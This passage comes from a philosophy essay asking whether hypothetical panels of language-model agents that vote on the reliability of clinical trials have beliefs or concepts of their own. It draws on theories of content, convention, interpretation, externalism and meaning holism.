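This account handles the famous journals sensibly if the members treat a journal's fame as a sign of sound methods. Fame would then produce yes votes only because soundness does, and a yes verdict on an unsound trial would be false. But the members might respond to fame separately, and keep approving trials in famous journals even if they stopped responding to sound methods. Then neither link would depend on the other in the way Fodor requires, and his conditions would give no reason to say that the verdict means "sound".

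The counting panel has a more basic difficulty, much like one Fodor discussed for vision. If dogs cause a state only through a certain pattern on the retina, the state seems to mean that pattern rather than dogs. Likewise, soundness affects the panel's verdict only through the votes. If engineers broke the link between soundness and votes, two yes votes would still produce "reliable", but if they broke the link between votes and verdict, soundness would no longer affect the verdict either. So Fodor's conditions seem to imply that "reliable" means "at least two members voted yes", which would make the verdict true whenever the software counts correctly.

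The recording panel avoids this if retraction notices can change an entry without a new vote. But if an entry can change by several routes, there may be no single link on which all the others depend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this problem, in the case of vision, threatens to leave the visual state with no meaning.

### Millikan's producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan's theory gives more weight to what uses a state. She treats a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, and natural selection or learning must have designed the two to work together. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers survive when there was danger and otherwise wasted their energy, so the splash means that there is danger there and then. Splashes mean this even though beavers have often splashed when there was no danger. More generally,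 a message's content is the condition that explains why consumers' responses succeeded on the past occasions that kept such consumers in existence. *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive.

A message must also belong to a system in which changes to the message match changes in what it represents. "Trial 17: reliable" belongs to such a system, since replacing 17 with 18 gives a message about trial 18.

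The counting panel has no consumer of its own. Its verdict may be a message to the hospital's doctors, and Millikan allows producers and consumers to be separate individuals, but then the panel is only the producer. The recording panel is more promising because its drafting step consumes the record. However, if the engineers simply wrote that step, its function comes from their intentions, as a trackpad's does, and a theory of underived content can't rely on intentions. The hospital might instead keep drafting steps whose advice works and replace the others. If the advice usually works because the trials behind it are sound, the record comes to mean that they are sound, and the entries for unsound trials in famous journals are false.

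Millikan's theory makes content depend on the actual reasons for a system's survival, which may be surprising. Pietroski objects to the theory with the example of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, and they happen to avoid predators in the valley. Pietroski thinks the state is about red, but on Millikan's theory it is about the absence of predators. Likewise, if the hospital kept the recording panel only because nobody complains about advice based on famous journals, "reliable" in the record would mean something like "unlikely to bring complaints", and the entries for unsound famous trials would be true. This seems less strange for the panel than for the kimu, because someone who learned why the hospital kept the panel might well say that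 "reliable" had come to mean that there.

### Accounts based on past contact

*Distributing cognition* (Huebner 2008) presents Jesse Prinz's causal-historical theory, in which a state represents P if encounters with P reliably activate it and encounters with P helped the system acquire it. The engineers wrote the counting panel's two possible outputs before it had processed any trial, so its verdict has no such history. The recording panel's feed provides encounters, but these help the panel acquire the verdict state only if they change how the panel works. Encounters with sound trials did shape the tuned panel's settings. If the tuning also included unsound trials in famous journals, and the panel approved those too, the theory needs another way to exclude them from what the verdict represents.

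On a causal-historical account, what a word refers to depends on the history of its use in a whole community. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because other people have passed his name down to us. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in much the same way from the community that produced their training text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that reference on this view doesn't depend mainly on what a speaker can tell apart. So "reliable" means reliable in all three panels' verdicts, even though none of the panels can detect bad trials in famous journals, and their verdicts on those trials are false. But the verdicts inherit this content from the community, as do the minutes of the coin-tossing doctors.

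The two parts of "trial 17: reliable" may also need different explanations. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names to AI systems, and uses selected functions to explain how a state can attribute a property to a thing. The name "trial 17" could then get its content from a causal chain that runs back to one trial, while "reliable" could get its content from a function.

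### Rupert's argument that groups lack content

Robert Rupert doubts that real groups meet the conditions of any such theory. He presented his argument in *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005), and Huebner restates it theory by theory. In outline:

1. If a group has mental states of its own, some of its states have content that they don't derive from the content of states in another system.
2. On our best naturalistic theories, such content requires mechanisms like perception, the right causal laws, or a history of selection or learning.
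3. Groups as such lack these mechanisms, even though their members have them.
4. So groups as such lack contentful states.

Rupert means the third premise to cover organisations such as courts, labour unions and corporations, whose best candidates for contentful states are documents like court opinions and press releases. A court has no senses of its own, and the facts of a case influence its opinion only through the people who write it. Groups also don't seem to have traits that vary and pass to descendants, so that successful ones spread. If a document gets its function in some other way, the members' mental states seem to explain how. Theories on which a representation shares the structure of what it represents don't help either, because the ink marks in a court's opinion don't have the structure of the legal ideas they express.

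Rupert called these points challenges that later work might overcome. The counting panel doesn't overcome them. But the premise about missing mechanisms is an empirical claim about human institutions, and engineers can build other kinds of group. In the recording panel, a retraction notice can change the record before any member has read it. In the tuned panel, the engineers varied the settings and kept the accurate ones. If they produced each round of settings by making small changes to the previous round's best, there was also a kind of inheritance.

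A feed by itself doesn't settle what the record means, though. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) argues that having content doesn't guarantee being able to detect and repair new errors. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same truth conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that produces plausible numbers. The recording panel's feed helps it correct mistakes about trials, but we can only call them mistakes if we already know what the record is supposed to match.

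### Huebner's defence of distributed cognition

Huebner's main reply is that the argument would also rule out much of what individual people represent. People with Capgras delusion can see a parent's face clearly but insist that the parent is an impostor. The most widely accepted explanation is that their visual recognition no longer triggers a feeling of familiarity. Huebner concludes that representing someone as your mother normally depends on several simpler systems, which already carry content. If a group can't represent anything because its parts do the representing, then a person can't represent her mother either.

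Huebner's example of a group that represents something is a naval ship's navigation crew, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied. To find the ship's position, some of the crew take bearings on landmarks, others measure depth, and others combine the results on a chart. Huebner says that the crew represents the ship's position, though no single member does. He argues that the crew's result meets Fodor's conditions: it varies with the ship's position in a lawful way, the position actually causes it, and wrong results occur only because the procedure usually gives right ones. He admits that the "laws" have exceptions, but says the same is true of brains.

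One could object that whoever reads the finished chart represents the position. Huebner answers that the captain merely uses the result to steer and needn't work it out again. This seems right about how the crew produces the result, but it doesn't show that the result has content apart from the people who can read it. A program, however, can combine three votes and pass the verdict to a drafting step without any agent or person seeing the combination, so there may be no reader who could have the content instead.

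Huebner makes a similar point about Millikan's theory. In a company, one department may survey customers and make graphs that another uses to choose a marketing plan, so a group of people can be the producer or the consumer of a representation. The company has no evolutionary history, but its employees do, and he thinks they can use their evolved representational abilities collectively. This explains how company documents have content. It gives less support to the claim that the content belongs to the company, because he grants that the employees' evolutionary history fixes that content.

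He also distinguishes recording from representing. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, he says a representation must stand in for something absent and help a system cope with its surroundings in ways that its design doesn't fully determine. By this test, the counting panel only records votes. The recording panel's entries meet the first requirement because they stand in for trials that nobody is currently examining. Whether they meet the second depends on how much the panel's design leaves open in the later steps.

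### Whether group states explain anything

Rupert has a separate argument that doesn't depend on any theory of content. As Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, puts it:

1. If nobody can show that group cognitive states do explanatory work of their own, and there is no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they don't exist.
2. Nobody has shown this, and there is no such reason.
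3. So we should tentatively conclude that they don't exist.

His example is Microsoft's hiring of an employee called Sally. We can explain her offer letter, her office key and her pay by what individual people thought and did, and by the documents they sent one another. Saying that Microsoft itself intended to develop an operating system adds nothing. We may be able to explain even an apparently intelligent pattern in a group without group states. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, animals of many species divide between the sites in roughly those proportions. Each great tit, on its own, visits sites in proportion to the food it has found there, so a hundred of them spread out efficiently just by each doing this.

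Goldstone and Gureckis reply, as does Huebner, that this argument would also rule out individual thoughts, because neurons could in principle explain everything a person does, yet we don't conclude that people have no thoughts. Rupert answers that we have independent evidence of our own thoughts. He also argues that replacing psychology with neuroscience would lose patterns that only psychology describes well, whereas replacing group thoughts with individual thoughts would lose no such patterns, because both explanations are psychological and one is redundant. Huebner objects that the same reasoning would eliminate a person's thoughts in favour of contentful states in parts of the brain. Rupert accepts part of this conclusion. He thinks that an individual's cognition just is the activity of those parts, so there are no further states at the level of the whole person.

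Rupert's argument implies that a panel's beliefs are redundant if its members have beliefs. But if the members have no cognitive states at all, they have no thoughts that could make the panel's redundant, and the comparison with neurons is more apt. Rupert could still say that a description of the software explains everything, and that we have no independent evidence of the panel's thoughts. Someone who disagreed would need to find patterns in the panel's behaviour that the software description leaves out. This seems hopeless for the counting panel but more realistic for the recording one.

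Group states that are useful in explanations might still not be beliefs of the human kind. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, compares the word "belief" with "jade", which turned out to cover two different minerals. Social scientists may explain a firm's behaviour well by ascribing beliefs to it, but this doesn't show that the firm's states are of the same kind as human beliefs, which interact with memory, fear and much else. A panel's record has very few such interactions.

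### When tuning gives a verdict a function

Similar questions about training arise for single models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what could connect a model's states to things in the world and not only to other words. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they answer that the states must carry information about the world and must have acquired the function of doing so through a history of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is a form of artificial selection that can supply such functions.

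What the training rewards matters a great deal. When a model first learns to predict text, it is scored on the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) doubts that this task gives a model functions directed at particular things in the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the task doesn't penalize a continuation for being false, whereas later fine-tuning tends to select against false answers because they are false.

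The same contrast applies to panels. Suppose engineers tuned a panel to reproduce the decisions of an earlier expert committee that trusted famous journals. The panel's verdict would have the function of predicting the committee's decision, and approving an unsound trial from a famous journal would count as a success. An invented set of 100 trials shows how tuning on whether trials were actually sound differs. Forty are sound, and each of the other 60 has exactly one serious flaw. Each panel member detects one kind of flaw and overlooks the rest.

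| Trials | Statistics agent | Assignment agent | Drop-out agent | Majority verdict | Unanimity verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sound | yes | yes | yes | reliable | reliable |
| 20 with bad statistics | no | yes | yes | reliable | not reliable |
| 20 with bad assignment | yes | no | yes | reliable | not reliable |
| 20 with too many drop-outs | yes | yes | no | reliable | not reliable |

Majority rule approves all 100 trials and is correct on 40 of them. Requiring unanimity makes the panel correct on all 100, although only half of each member's yes votes are correct. Tuning would therefore replace majority rule with unanimity and leave the members unchanged, because the panel's verdicts would then match the trials' soundness much better than any member's votes do. It is reasonable to say that such a verdict has a function of its own. If the engineers had instead tuned each member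 separately for accuracy and then counted the votes, the functions would belong to the votes.

Suppose now that the statistics agent has the defect, and approves four trials with bad statistics that appeared in famous journals. With unanimity, the panel is right about 96 trials, still far better than 40. The engineers keep the rule because of the 96 correct verdicts and despite the other four. This gives us a reason to say that the verdict's function is to track soundness and that the four verdicts are errors, without appealing to the meaning of the word "reliable". But if the tuning set had contained no unsound trials from famous journals, the panel would have scored 100. "Sound" and "sound or in a famous journal" would then explain its success equally well, and Fodor's worry about the fox would return. Engineers who want the verdict to have a definite content therefore have a reason to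 tune on cases where soundness and its usual signs don't occur together.

Tuning a voting rule may not be selection in the relevant sense. Many philosophers tie functions to traits that organisms copy and pass on, and a single choice among voting rules involves no copying. Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some things and discards others, as happens with connections in the brain, so on his view tuning counts.

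A more serious doubt is that the function may depend on the engineers' intentions after all, because they chose soundness as the target. This objection is weaker than it looks, because habits that people owe to their upbringing are still their own. When parents correct a child who calls a fox a dog, the corrections matter because they change what the child responds to. A critic could answer that the child's ability to learn evolved, while the panel's tuning program is entirely a tool. This answer will convince anyone who thinks every function must ultimately come from natural selection.

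Tuning also doesn't show that the panel's content is independent of its members' content. If the three yes votes mean that the statistics, the assignment and the drop-out rate are acceptable, then the unanimity rule combines those contents. The verdict has its own function, but Rupert could fairly say that its content still comes from the votes. If the votes mean nothing by themselves, however, the verdict's function could give it content that no member's state has.

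Because these functions depend on history, two identical panels can differ in content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person created by accident. Theories based on past selection imply that Swampman's thoughts have no content, at least to begin with. Similarly, an engineer might write the tuned panel's exact prompts and rule on the first attempt. Both panels would give the same verdict on every trial, but only the tuned one would have gained a function through its accuracy. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman would lack settled content at first. If the hospital then kept the untuned panel because its verdicts proved correct, that panel would begin to acquire the history it lacked.

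## Theories that tie content to shared use, interpretation and outside facts

Content may come from agreement as well as from a history of selection, since people can decide what a word will mean. In *Can Groups have Concepts?*, O'Madagain uses this fact to explain how a group could have a concept, which philosophers who ascribe beliefs to groups have said little about. On most views, beliefs are made of concepts, which are the parts of a thought that stand for things and properties. Someone who believes that the trial is reliable needs concepts of the trial and of reliability, and a group that believes it presumably needs them too. O'Madagain's examples are courts and committees, so applying his answer to panels goes beyond what he argued.

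### How a group can fix a meaning

His argument has five steps:

1. A group makes a joint judgment when each member does their part in the group's accepting some sentence, partly because they expect the others to do the same, and when all this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.
2. Nobody can accept a claim *because* others accept it without knowing that they are all accepting the same claim.
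3. So the members must share the sentence's meaning and know that they share it. It isn't enough if each happens to understand it in the same way.
4. A convention, as the philosopher David Lewis defined it, gives a group a knowingly shared meaning.
5. A group can adopt such a meaning even if no member favours it, so the meaning can belong to the group.

Lewis thought of a convention as an arbitrary solution to a problem that people keep having to solve together. It doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on as long as they all choose the same one, and once most people drive on the right, everyone has a reason to do so. On his account, a population uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Being truthful means trying to say only what is true in the language, and being trusting means taking other speakers to be truthful in it. Jackman (1999),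 in *Convention and Language*, lists the conditions Lewis arrived at in the 1970s:

- The members are regularly truthful and trusting in the language.
- They believe that they are, because of their experience of one another's past truthfulness and trust.
- The expectation that others will conform gives each member a good reason to conform.
- Given that most members conform, they want everyone to.
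- A different regularity could have served instead.
- All of these facts are common knowledge among the members.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis's 1969 conditions for a convention were about what people prefer to do. They didn't fit trust, because coming to believe someone isn't an action, so he later allowed reasons for belief as well.

Many philosophers doubt that conventions explain language in general. Donald Davidson's example was the character Mrs Malaprop, who calls a guest "the very pineapple of politeness". Her listeners understand her, though nobody has a convention of using "pineapple" that way. Other critics point out that a language contains infinitely many sentences, but speakers have evidence about how others use only a few of them. O'Madagain thinks both objections matter much less for joint judgments. Mrs Malaprop doesn't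 know that her listeners use the word differently, and people can't make a judgment together if they are unaware of such a difference. The members of a court also need to share only the meanings of the sentences they rule on, and there may be just one. A panel's agenda is likewise finite and usually short.

His main example of a group that fixes a meaning is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), although a different body, the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), adopts the definitions. According to the BIPM's *metre*, a platinum-iridium bar defined the metre from 1889 until 1960, when a wavelength of light from krypton replaced it. Since 1983 the metre has been the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, though the wording changed in 2018. According to the CGPM's *Definition of the metre* (1983), the CGPM replaced the krypton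 definition because it was no longer precise enough for every purpose, lasers gave more reproducible results, and the change would cause no appreciable break with earlier measurements.

These decisions have always been unanimous, but O'Madagain notes that the rules require only a majority. So he imagines a vote in which a third of the voters think the new definition isn't precise enough, another third think it breaks with the old one, and the rest think it isn't reproducible. Two-thirds of the voters still think each requirement is met, so a body that votes on each requirement separately has to adopt the definition, although every voter considers it inadequate. Two physicists might then argue about whether a metre is longer than 1/300,000,000 of the distance light travels in a second (it is). They would both defer to the official definition, and no single person's idea of a metre would settle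 the dispute.

This is a good argument that a group can decide what a word means, but it doesn't show that a group could have concepts if its members had none. The voters could vote on the definition only because they already understood "light", "vacuum" and "second", and once it is in force, each of them can understand and use it. If a panel's members understand nothing, they have no meanings to choose from.

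O'Madagain also answers Rupert's argument that groups lack the mechanisms, such as perception, on which the best theories of content depend. O'Madagain replies that a concept only has to fix what the parts of a thought stand for. Some theories identify concepts by the inferences they allow, and others treat them as abstract objects. Neither kind mentions perception, and neither is obviously absurd, so having perceptions can't be part of what "concept" means. That is enough to show that group concepts are possible. But Rupert could accept this and still say that the true theories do require such mechanisms.

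### Panels with and without an agreed definition

The painkiller panel's members vote in parallel and have no contact. They may well use "reliable" in the same way, since they learned from much the same text, but they fail most of Lewis's other conditions. No member has experience of the others' truthfulness or bases its own use of the word on theirs. They can't have common knowledge of a shared meaning if none knows that the panel exists. On O'Madagain's account, this panel makes no joint judgment and has no concept of reliability of its own.

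The panel's members may take part in a wider convention among English speakers, but that doesn't give the panel a concept of its own. Ruth Millikan's account of convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with Lewis's, makes it easier to defend the claim that the members take part. For Millikan, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce mainly because of precedent, and they needn't reason about one another. They reproduce a pattern if they would have behaved differently had the earlier instances been different. A language model's use of "reliable" fits this description, because the model would use the word differently if the writers of its training text had. But this convention belongs to English speakers in general, and the panel only continues it.

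Suppose the three agents discuss the word before they vote. One proposes that a result is reliable if a repeat of the trial would probably find an effect in the same direction. An obvious alternative would be to require an effect of about the same size, but the others accept the proposal. All three try the definition on a few practice cases, and the software keeps the whole exchange in every member's context, so each has a record of how the others use the word. If the instructions also state that every member has the same record, the members have something close to common knowledge. This panel comes much closer to meeting Lewis's conditions, provided that its members can expect and know things, and that they apply the definition instead of continuing to vote for tidy reports.

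Agents don't make a joint judgment just by voting on a claim, because each could vote without regard to the others. Each would also have to commit to upholding the verdict because the others make the same commitment, much as on Gilbert's account.

Researchers have tested whether language-model agents can settle on a shared word without discussing it. In the "naming game", pairs of agents repeatedly choose a word, and both score if they choose the same one. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulates this game with two words and agents that start with empty memories and choose according to probabilities taken from four language models. Some populations never converge in runs of up to 100,000 rounds. Those that do agree may not do so for the reason Lewis had in mind, which is that each agent chooses a word because the others do. In *Emergent social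 conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups choosing between "Q" and "M" settled on "M" in all 40 runs, and groups choosing between "Alice" and "Bob" always settled on "Alice". For "F" and "J" the result was 24 runs to 16, which could easily be chance. When agents could choose any of the 26 letters, they preferred "A" before they had any memory of other agents, and the groups settled on "A". If each agent would have picked "A" anyway, the others' choices aren't its main reason for doing so.

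The words in these games also don't name anything, so an agreement to say "M" gives it no content. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) comes closer to what a panel would need. It tests whether agents reach a stable shared meaning for a new label when they receive the label from outside and have to connect it to examples they perceive. Panels that include doctors may have an extra difficulty, since *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that models and people don't form them with each other.

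### What an ideal interpreter would make of a panel

Interpretationists ascribe to a system whatever beliefs best explain what it does, and they don't require a group's members to agree on anything. Chalmers distinguishes Davidson's version, in which an imagined interpreter knows only how the system behaves, from Lewis's, in which the interpreter knows all the physical facts about the system and must work out its beliefs, desires and meanings from them.

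*Hybrid collective intentionality* (Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello 2020) extends Lewis's version to groups. It uses an imaginary interpreter to show how underlying facts determine what a system believes. Other things being equal, the best interpretation is simple and unified and makes the system as rational as possible. Roughly, a rational system updates its beliefs on its evidence as probability theory requires, and chooses the actions with the highest expected value given what it believes and wants. If several interpretations tie for best, there is no fact about what the system believes wherever they disagree.

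Brouwer and colleagues apply this to "hybrid" collectives, which combine people and machines, and they allow for collectives that are entirely artificial. In their main thought experiment, Starbucks believes it should expand into Namibia because one of its managers does. The company then introduces planning software that gives the same answers, and adopts a policy of following its recommendations. Starbucks still has the belief, but now because of the software. Brouwer and colleagues see no reason to stop ascribing beliefs to Starbucks even if it went on replacing its parts until no people were left, provided it behaved as before. It would still be a *collective* agent only if some of its parts were agents and their agency helped explain what the company did.

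To interpret a group, an interpreter has to identify the group's evidence and actions, which can differ from what its members think and do. An airline's aircraft buyer may have opinions about breakfast cereal, but these aren't part of the airline's evidence because they don't affect its decisions. A rain sensor that raises a taxi company's prices has no beliefs, but its signal is part of the company's evidence. When an airport's safety door closes automatically, that can be an action of airport security. The interpreter therefore works out the group's structure and beliefs together, and prefers the structure that makes the group most rational.

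Besides the painkiller panel's verdicts, the interpreter can use the trial reports, the prompts, the members' written reasoning and activations, the voting rule, the database, and whatever the hospital does with the entries. The verdicts alone don't show whether the panel means "sound" or "tidy" if all the sound trials have tidy reports. An interpreter who knows all the physical facts also knows how the panel would vote on an untidy report of a sound trial. A no vote would support "tidy", but the panel might instead mean "sound" and wrongly believe that careless writers run careless trials. To choose between these readings, the interpreter has to look at what the rest of the system does with the verdict, such as whether it predicts that other researchers will fail to get the same result.

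A system's desires raise a similar problem. Let p be the probability that the hospital's system gives to the trial's being reliable, B the benefit it sees in relying on a reliable trial, and H the harm it sees in relying on an unreliable one. Relying on the trial is rational if

pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H/(B + H).

If the system cares equally about B and H, p only has to be above 0.5. If it considers the harm nine times greater than the benefit, p has to be above 0.9. So the same action could express a weak belief and little concern about harm, or a strong belief and a lot of concern. Only further choices can distinguish these two cases. A panel that only issues verdicts makes no further choices, so an interpreter may find many combinations of belief and desire that fit it equally well. Its verdicts would then have indeterminate content, apart from what they inherit from the English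 word.

Interpretationism also doesn't replace the theories based on causes and functions. Brouwer and colleagues assume that the group's evidence and choices already have content, and they refer readers to the philosopher Robbie Williams, who explains that content with a theory of biological functions. So before interpretation can start, we again face the question of whether a panel's evidence is about trials or only about the text of reports.

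### Facts outside the panel

Externalism is the view that content depends partly on facts outside the thinker. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because other speakers could tell them apart. Tyler Burge imagined a man, usually called Bert, who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and Bert gives up the belief. Bert seems to have had a false belief about arthritis. If everyone around him had used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, he would have had a true belief about those, even if nothing inside him had been different.

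Jackman argues that these cases undermine Lewis's account of convention. Bert is regularly truthful in a language in which "arthritis" covers the thigh, not in English, so going by what speakers do and expect gets his language wrong. Deference to experts might solve this, but Bert thinks he already knows what the word means, and sometimes there are no experts. In the eighteenth century, for example, nobody could have told water from a chemically different liquid that looked and tasted the same. The panel that agreed on a definition faces the same problem on a small scale, because its members may share the definition "a repeat would probably find an effect in the same direction" and still not know exactly what counts as a repeat.

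Philosophers disagree about whether language models can defer to anyone in this way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes "weak deference", which only requires a speaker to pick up a word by interacting with a community that already uses it with a certain reference. The paper objects that, for Saul Kripke, borrowing a reference also requires intending to use the word as the community does. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that language models don't belong to any linguistic community. Bert's thoughts are about arthritis only because he belongs to one, and he also accepts correction. An agent whose context never includes objections has less claim to be deferring than one that revises its use of a word when a statistician corrects it.

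In *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, Epstein (2022) rejects "Members Only", his name for the idea that members' attitudes settle what a group thinks. Externalism might seem to refute the idea, but he thinks several popular arguments against Members Only fail.

| Argument against Members Only | Epstein's assessment |
|---|---|
| Outside facts help to fix the content of members' attitudes | fails |
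| Outside facts decide who the members are | fails |
| Some social bodies include equipment as well as people | plausible, but such bodies are hybrids and not groups |
| A group's actions depend on outside facts, and its attitudes must fit its actions | succeeds, though it is complicated |
| A group's mind extends into notebooks and other objects | doubtful |
| Outside facts help to fix the content of the group's own attitudes | promising |

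The argument from individual content fails because outside facts might affect the group's attitudes only by affecting its members' attitudes. Even if botanists determine what each committee member means by "elm", the members' attitudes, with that content, might still determine everything the committee thinks. To refute Members Only, we have to find something that changes the group's attitudes while the members' attitudes, including their content, stay the same.

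Epstein illustrates this possibility with an art collection. Matisse is part of the explanation of why a certain painting exists. Albert Barnes isn't, but he is part of the explanation of why the Barnes Collection exists, because he put it together. A group's attitudes might likewise depend on something that none of its members' attitudes depends on. In Epstein's example, George remembers "the categorical something-or-other" and Martha remembers "the something-or-other imperative". They have a thought about the categorical imperative only as a pair, and its content depends on experts on Kant. Epstein admits that such cases need more work. They also don't transfer easily to voting, since every member of a panel votes on a complete claim. They are a better fit for systems in which software assembles a claim from fragments that different agents have found.

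Members Only has a simpler problem with panels, because the same votes can give different verdicts under different rules. List and Pettit answer similar cases about human groups by saying that differences in organisation show up in the members, who are disposed to count votes differently, but in the painkiller panel the software counts the votes. Epstein would probably class a panel with its own software and database as a hybrid, and he thinks it is unsurprising if a hybrid's attitudes depend on more than its members' attitudes. This shows only that the votes don't settle which verdict the panel reaches, not whether outside facts can change what the verdict means.

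### The same panel in two institutions

Two hypothetical panels run on the same model with the same prompts. Both receive the report of trial 17, and their members reason and vote identically: yes, yes and no. One panel works for a drug regulator. Under the statute that governs the regulator's findings, a result is "reliable" only if the researchers registered the trial before enrolling any patients and an independent auditor checked the data. The other panel works for a news site, which prints "reliable" next to stories about trials and has never defined the word. The prompts mention neither the statute nor the site. Trial 17 was well run and passed its audit, but the researchers registered it a week late. The regulator's verdict is therefore false if it has the statutory meaning, while the news site's is presumably true if it has the ordinary meaning.

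Theories based only on the members and their votes give both verdicts the same content. On the summative account, for example, each panel believes whatever its two yes votes express. Theories based on causes and functions give the same result as long as the panels also have the same history. The contents could differ if the regulator kept its panel because the verdicts held up under the statute, while the news site kept its panel because readers liked the labels.

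On O'Madagain's account, neither panel has a concept of reliability, because the members vote without contact with one another. The legislature that passed the statute may have one, for the same reason as the body that defined the metre. If the regulator's staff know the statute's definition and expect one another to follow it, they share that meaning too. The journalists at the news site share only the ordinary English word. The two published findings therefore differ in content, even though the panels don't.

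An interpreter's answer depends on how much of each institution they consider. If they consider only the panels, they find the same evidence and the same dispositions, so they have little reason to interpret the panels differently. But suppose the regulator's lawyers withdraw the finding when they discover the late registration, and would do so even if every scientist agreed that the trial was sound. Then the best interpretation of the regulator as a whole is that it took the trial to meet the statutory test and found out that it didn't. If the news site does nothing with its label except print it, an interpreter may be unable to tell whether the site means "sound", "probably true" or "safe to report".

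Some externalists about individual content might say that agents inside the regulator belong to its community, so their votes have the statutory meaning even though they have never seen the statute, just as Bert's word has a meaning he doesn't fully know. This seems doubtful unless someone corrects the agents when they depart from that meaning. More plausibly, the votes keep their ordinary meaning and the regulator gives the verdict a new one, which is the sort of group-level dependence Epstein finds promising. The case isn't a counterexample to Members Only as he defines it, though, because a regulator with staff, files and software is a hybrid.

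Brouwer and colleagues describe an earlier example of his in which an institution gives its members' opinions a status they don't have by themselves. The board of the Massachusetts Bay Transport Authority can raise subway fares only when an official who isn't a board member has gavelled it into session. Without the gavel, even complete agreement among the members isn't a decision. The regulator's statute would do more, since it would affect the content of a decision as well as whether there is one.

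If the news site bought the regulator's panel and ran it unchanged, the statute would not come with it, and nobody would think that the site's labels now meant "registered in time and audited". So the statutory content belonged to the regulator rather than the panel. But if the panel stored the definition, checked each trial against it and corrected earlier verdicts that didn't fit, it would bring the definition to the news site. Its verdicts might then keep the meaning they had at the regulator, at least until the site's editors changed how the panel worked. However, its members would no longer be identical to those of the site's old panel, and they would probably have voted no on trial 17 because it was registered late.

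The news site's panel could also affect what "reliable" means outside the panel. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that if meaning depends on a community's practices, a technology that takes part in those practices can alter them. If enough readers learned from the site which trials to call reliable, and experts adopted the readers' usage, ordinary usage could shift towards the panel's. Some verdicts that are now mistakes would then be correct, without any change in the panel or the trials.

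## Holism about meaning

Readers who learned from the news site which trials to call "reliable" would also learn what to conclude when a trial is called reliable, such as that a drug is worth asking a doctor about. Many philosophers think that such conclusions are part of what a word means. If they are right, a verdict's meaning depends partly on the other claims that the panel, or its members, connect with it. This is a difficulty for the view that panels have beliefs with content, because the members may connect the verdict with different claims, and the panel itself may connect it with almost none.

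### Atomism, molecularism and holism

Philosophers disagree about how many of a word's connections matter to its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) distinguishes three positions, which treat "reliable" as follows:

- *Atomism.* The word means what it does independently of every other word. Fodor's causal theory is an example, since a state could mean "reliable" because of how reliable trials cause it, whatever else the thinker believes.
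- *Molecularism.* The meaning depends on a few connections, such as "if a result is reliable, a repeat of the trial would probably find the same thing."
- *Holism.* The meaning depends on all the connections, so a change in the meaning of any word changes the meaning of every other. Even the inference from "this result is reliable" to "this result is not a building" counts.

The standard argument for holism is short:

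1. Some of the inferences that people make with a word are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are, all of them are.
3. So all of them are.

Atomists deny the first premise and molecularists deny the second. The usual support for the second premise is W. V. Quine's argument that no principled line separates truths that hold because of meaning from truths that hold because of how the world is. For example, the inference from "the study is reliable" to "a repeat would probably agree" seems to depend on meaning, while the inference to "the study was probably expensive" seems to depend on facts about the world. The inference to "the doctors didn't choose who got the drug" is harder to classify.

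The lack of a principled line doesn't prove the second premise. Block (1998) points out in *Holism* that no such line separates bald men from other men either, and we don't conclude that everyone is bald. He still thinks the argument raises a difficulty for molecularists, because they have to say which inferences fix meaning. Holists have a related problem. If only inferences that hold because of meaning alone can fix meaning, and there are none, then no inferences fix meaning. Holism also gets some support from how people learn science. Students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together while learning to solve problems, rather than from definitions in familiar terms.

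Ludwig (1993) argues in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?* that holism about the meaning of sentences could apparently be true without holism about the content of thoughts, since two people can share a language and still disagree about a great deal. This matters for panels because their members vote on English sentences, such as "trial 17: reliable". If holism is true only of sentences, three members with very different beliefs could still vote on a sentence with one meaning. An argument that their votes concern different propositions has to rely on holism about thoughts.

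### Holism in language models

Language models seem to treat word meaning holistically. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, trace this to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. In their toy example, "dog" occurs near "paws", "bark" and "wing" 50, 77 and 3 times. The counts for "cat" are 48, 4 and 2, and for "bird" 0, 10 and 47. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

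cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This gives about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". The position of "cat" in the model depends only on its relations to other words, so new text can change that position.

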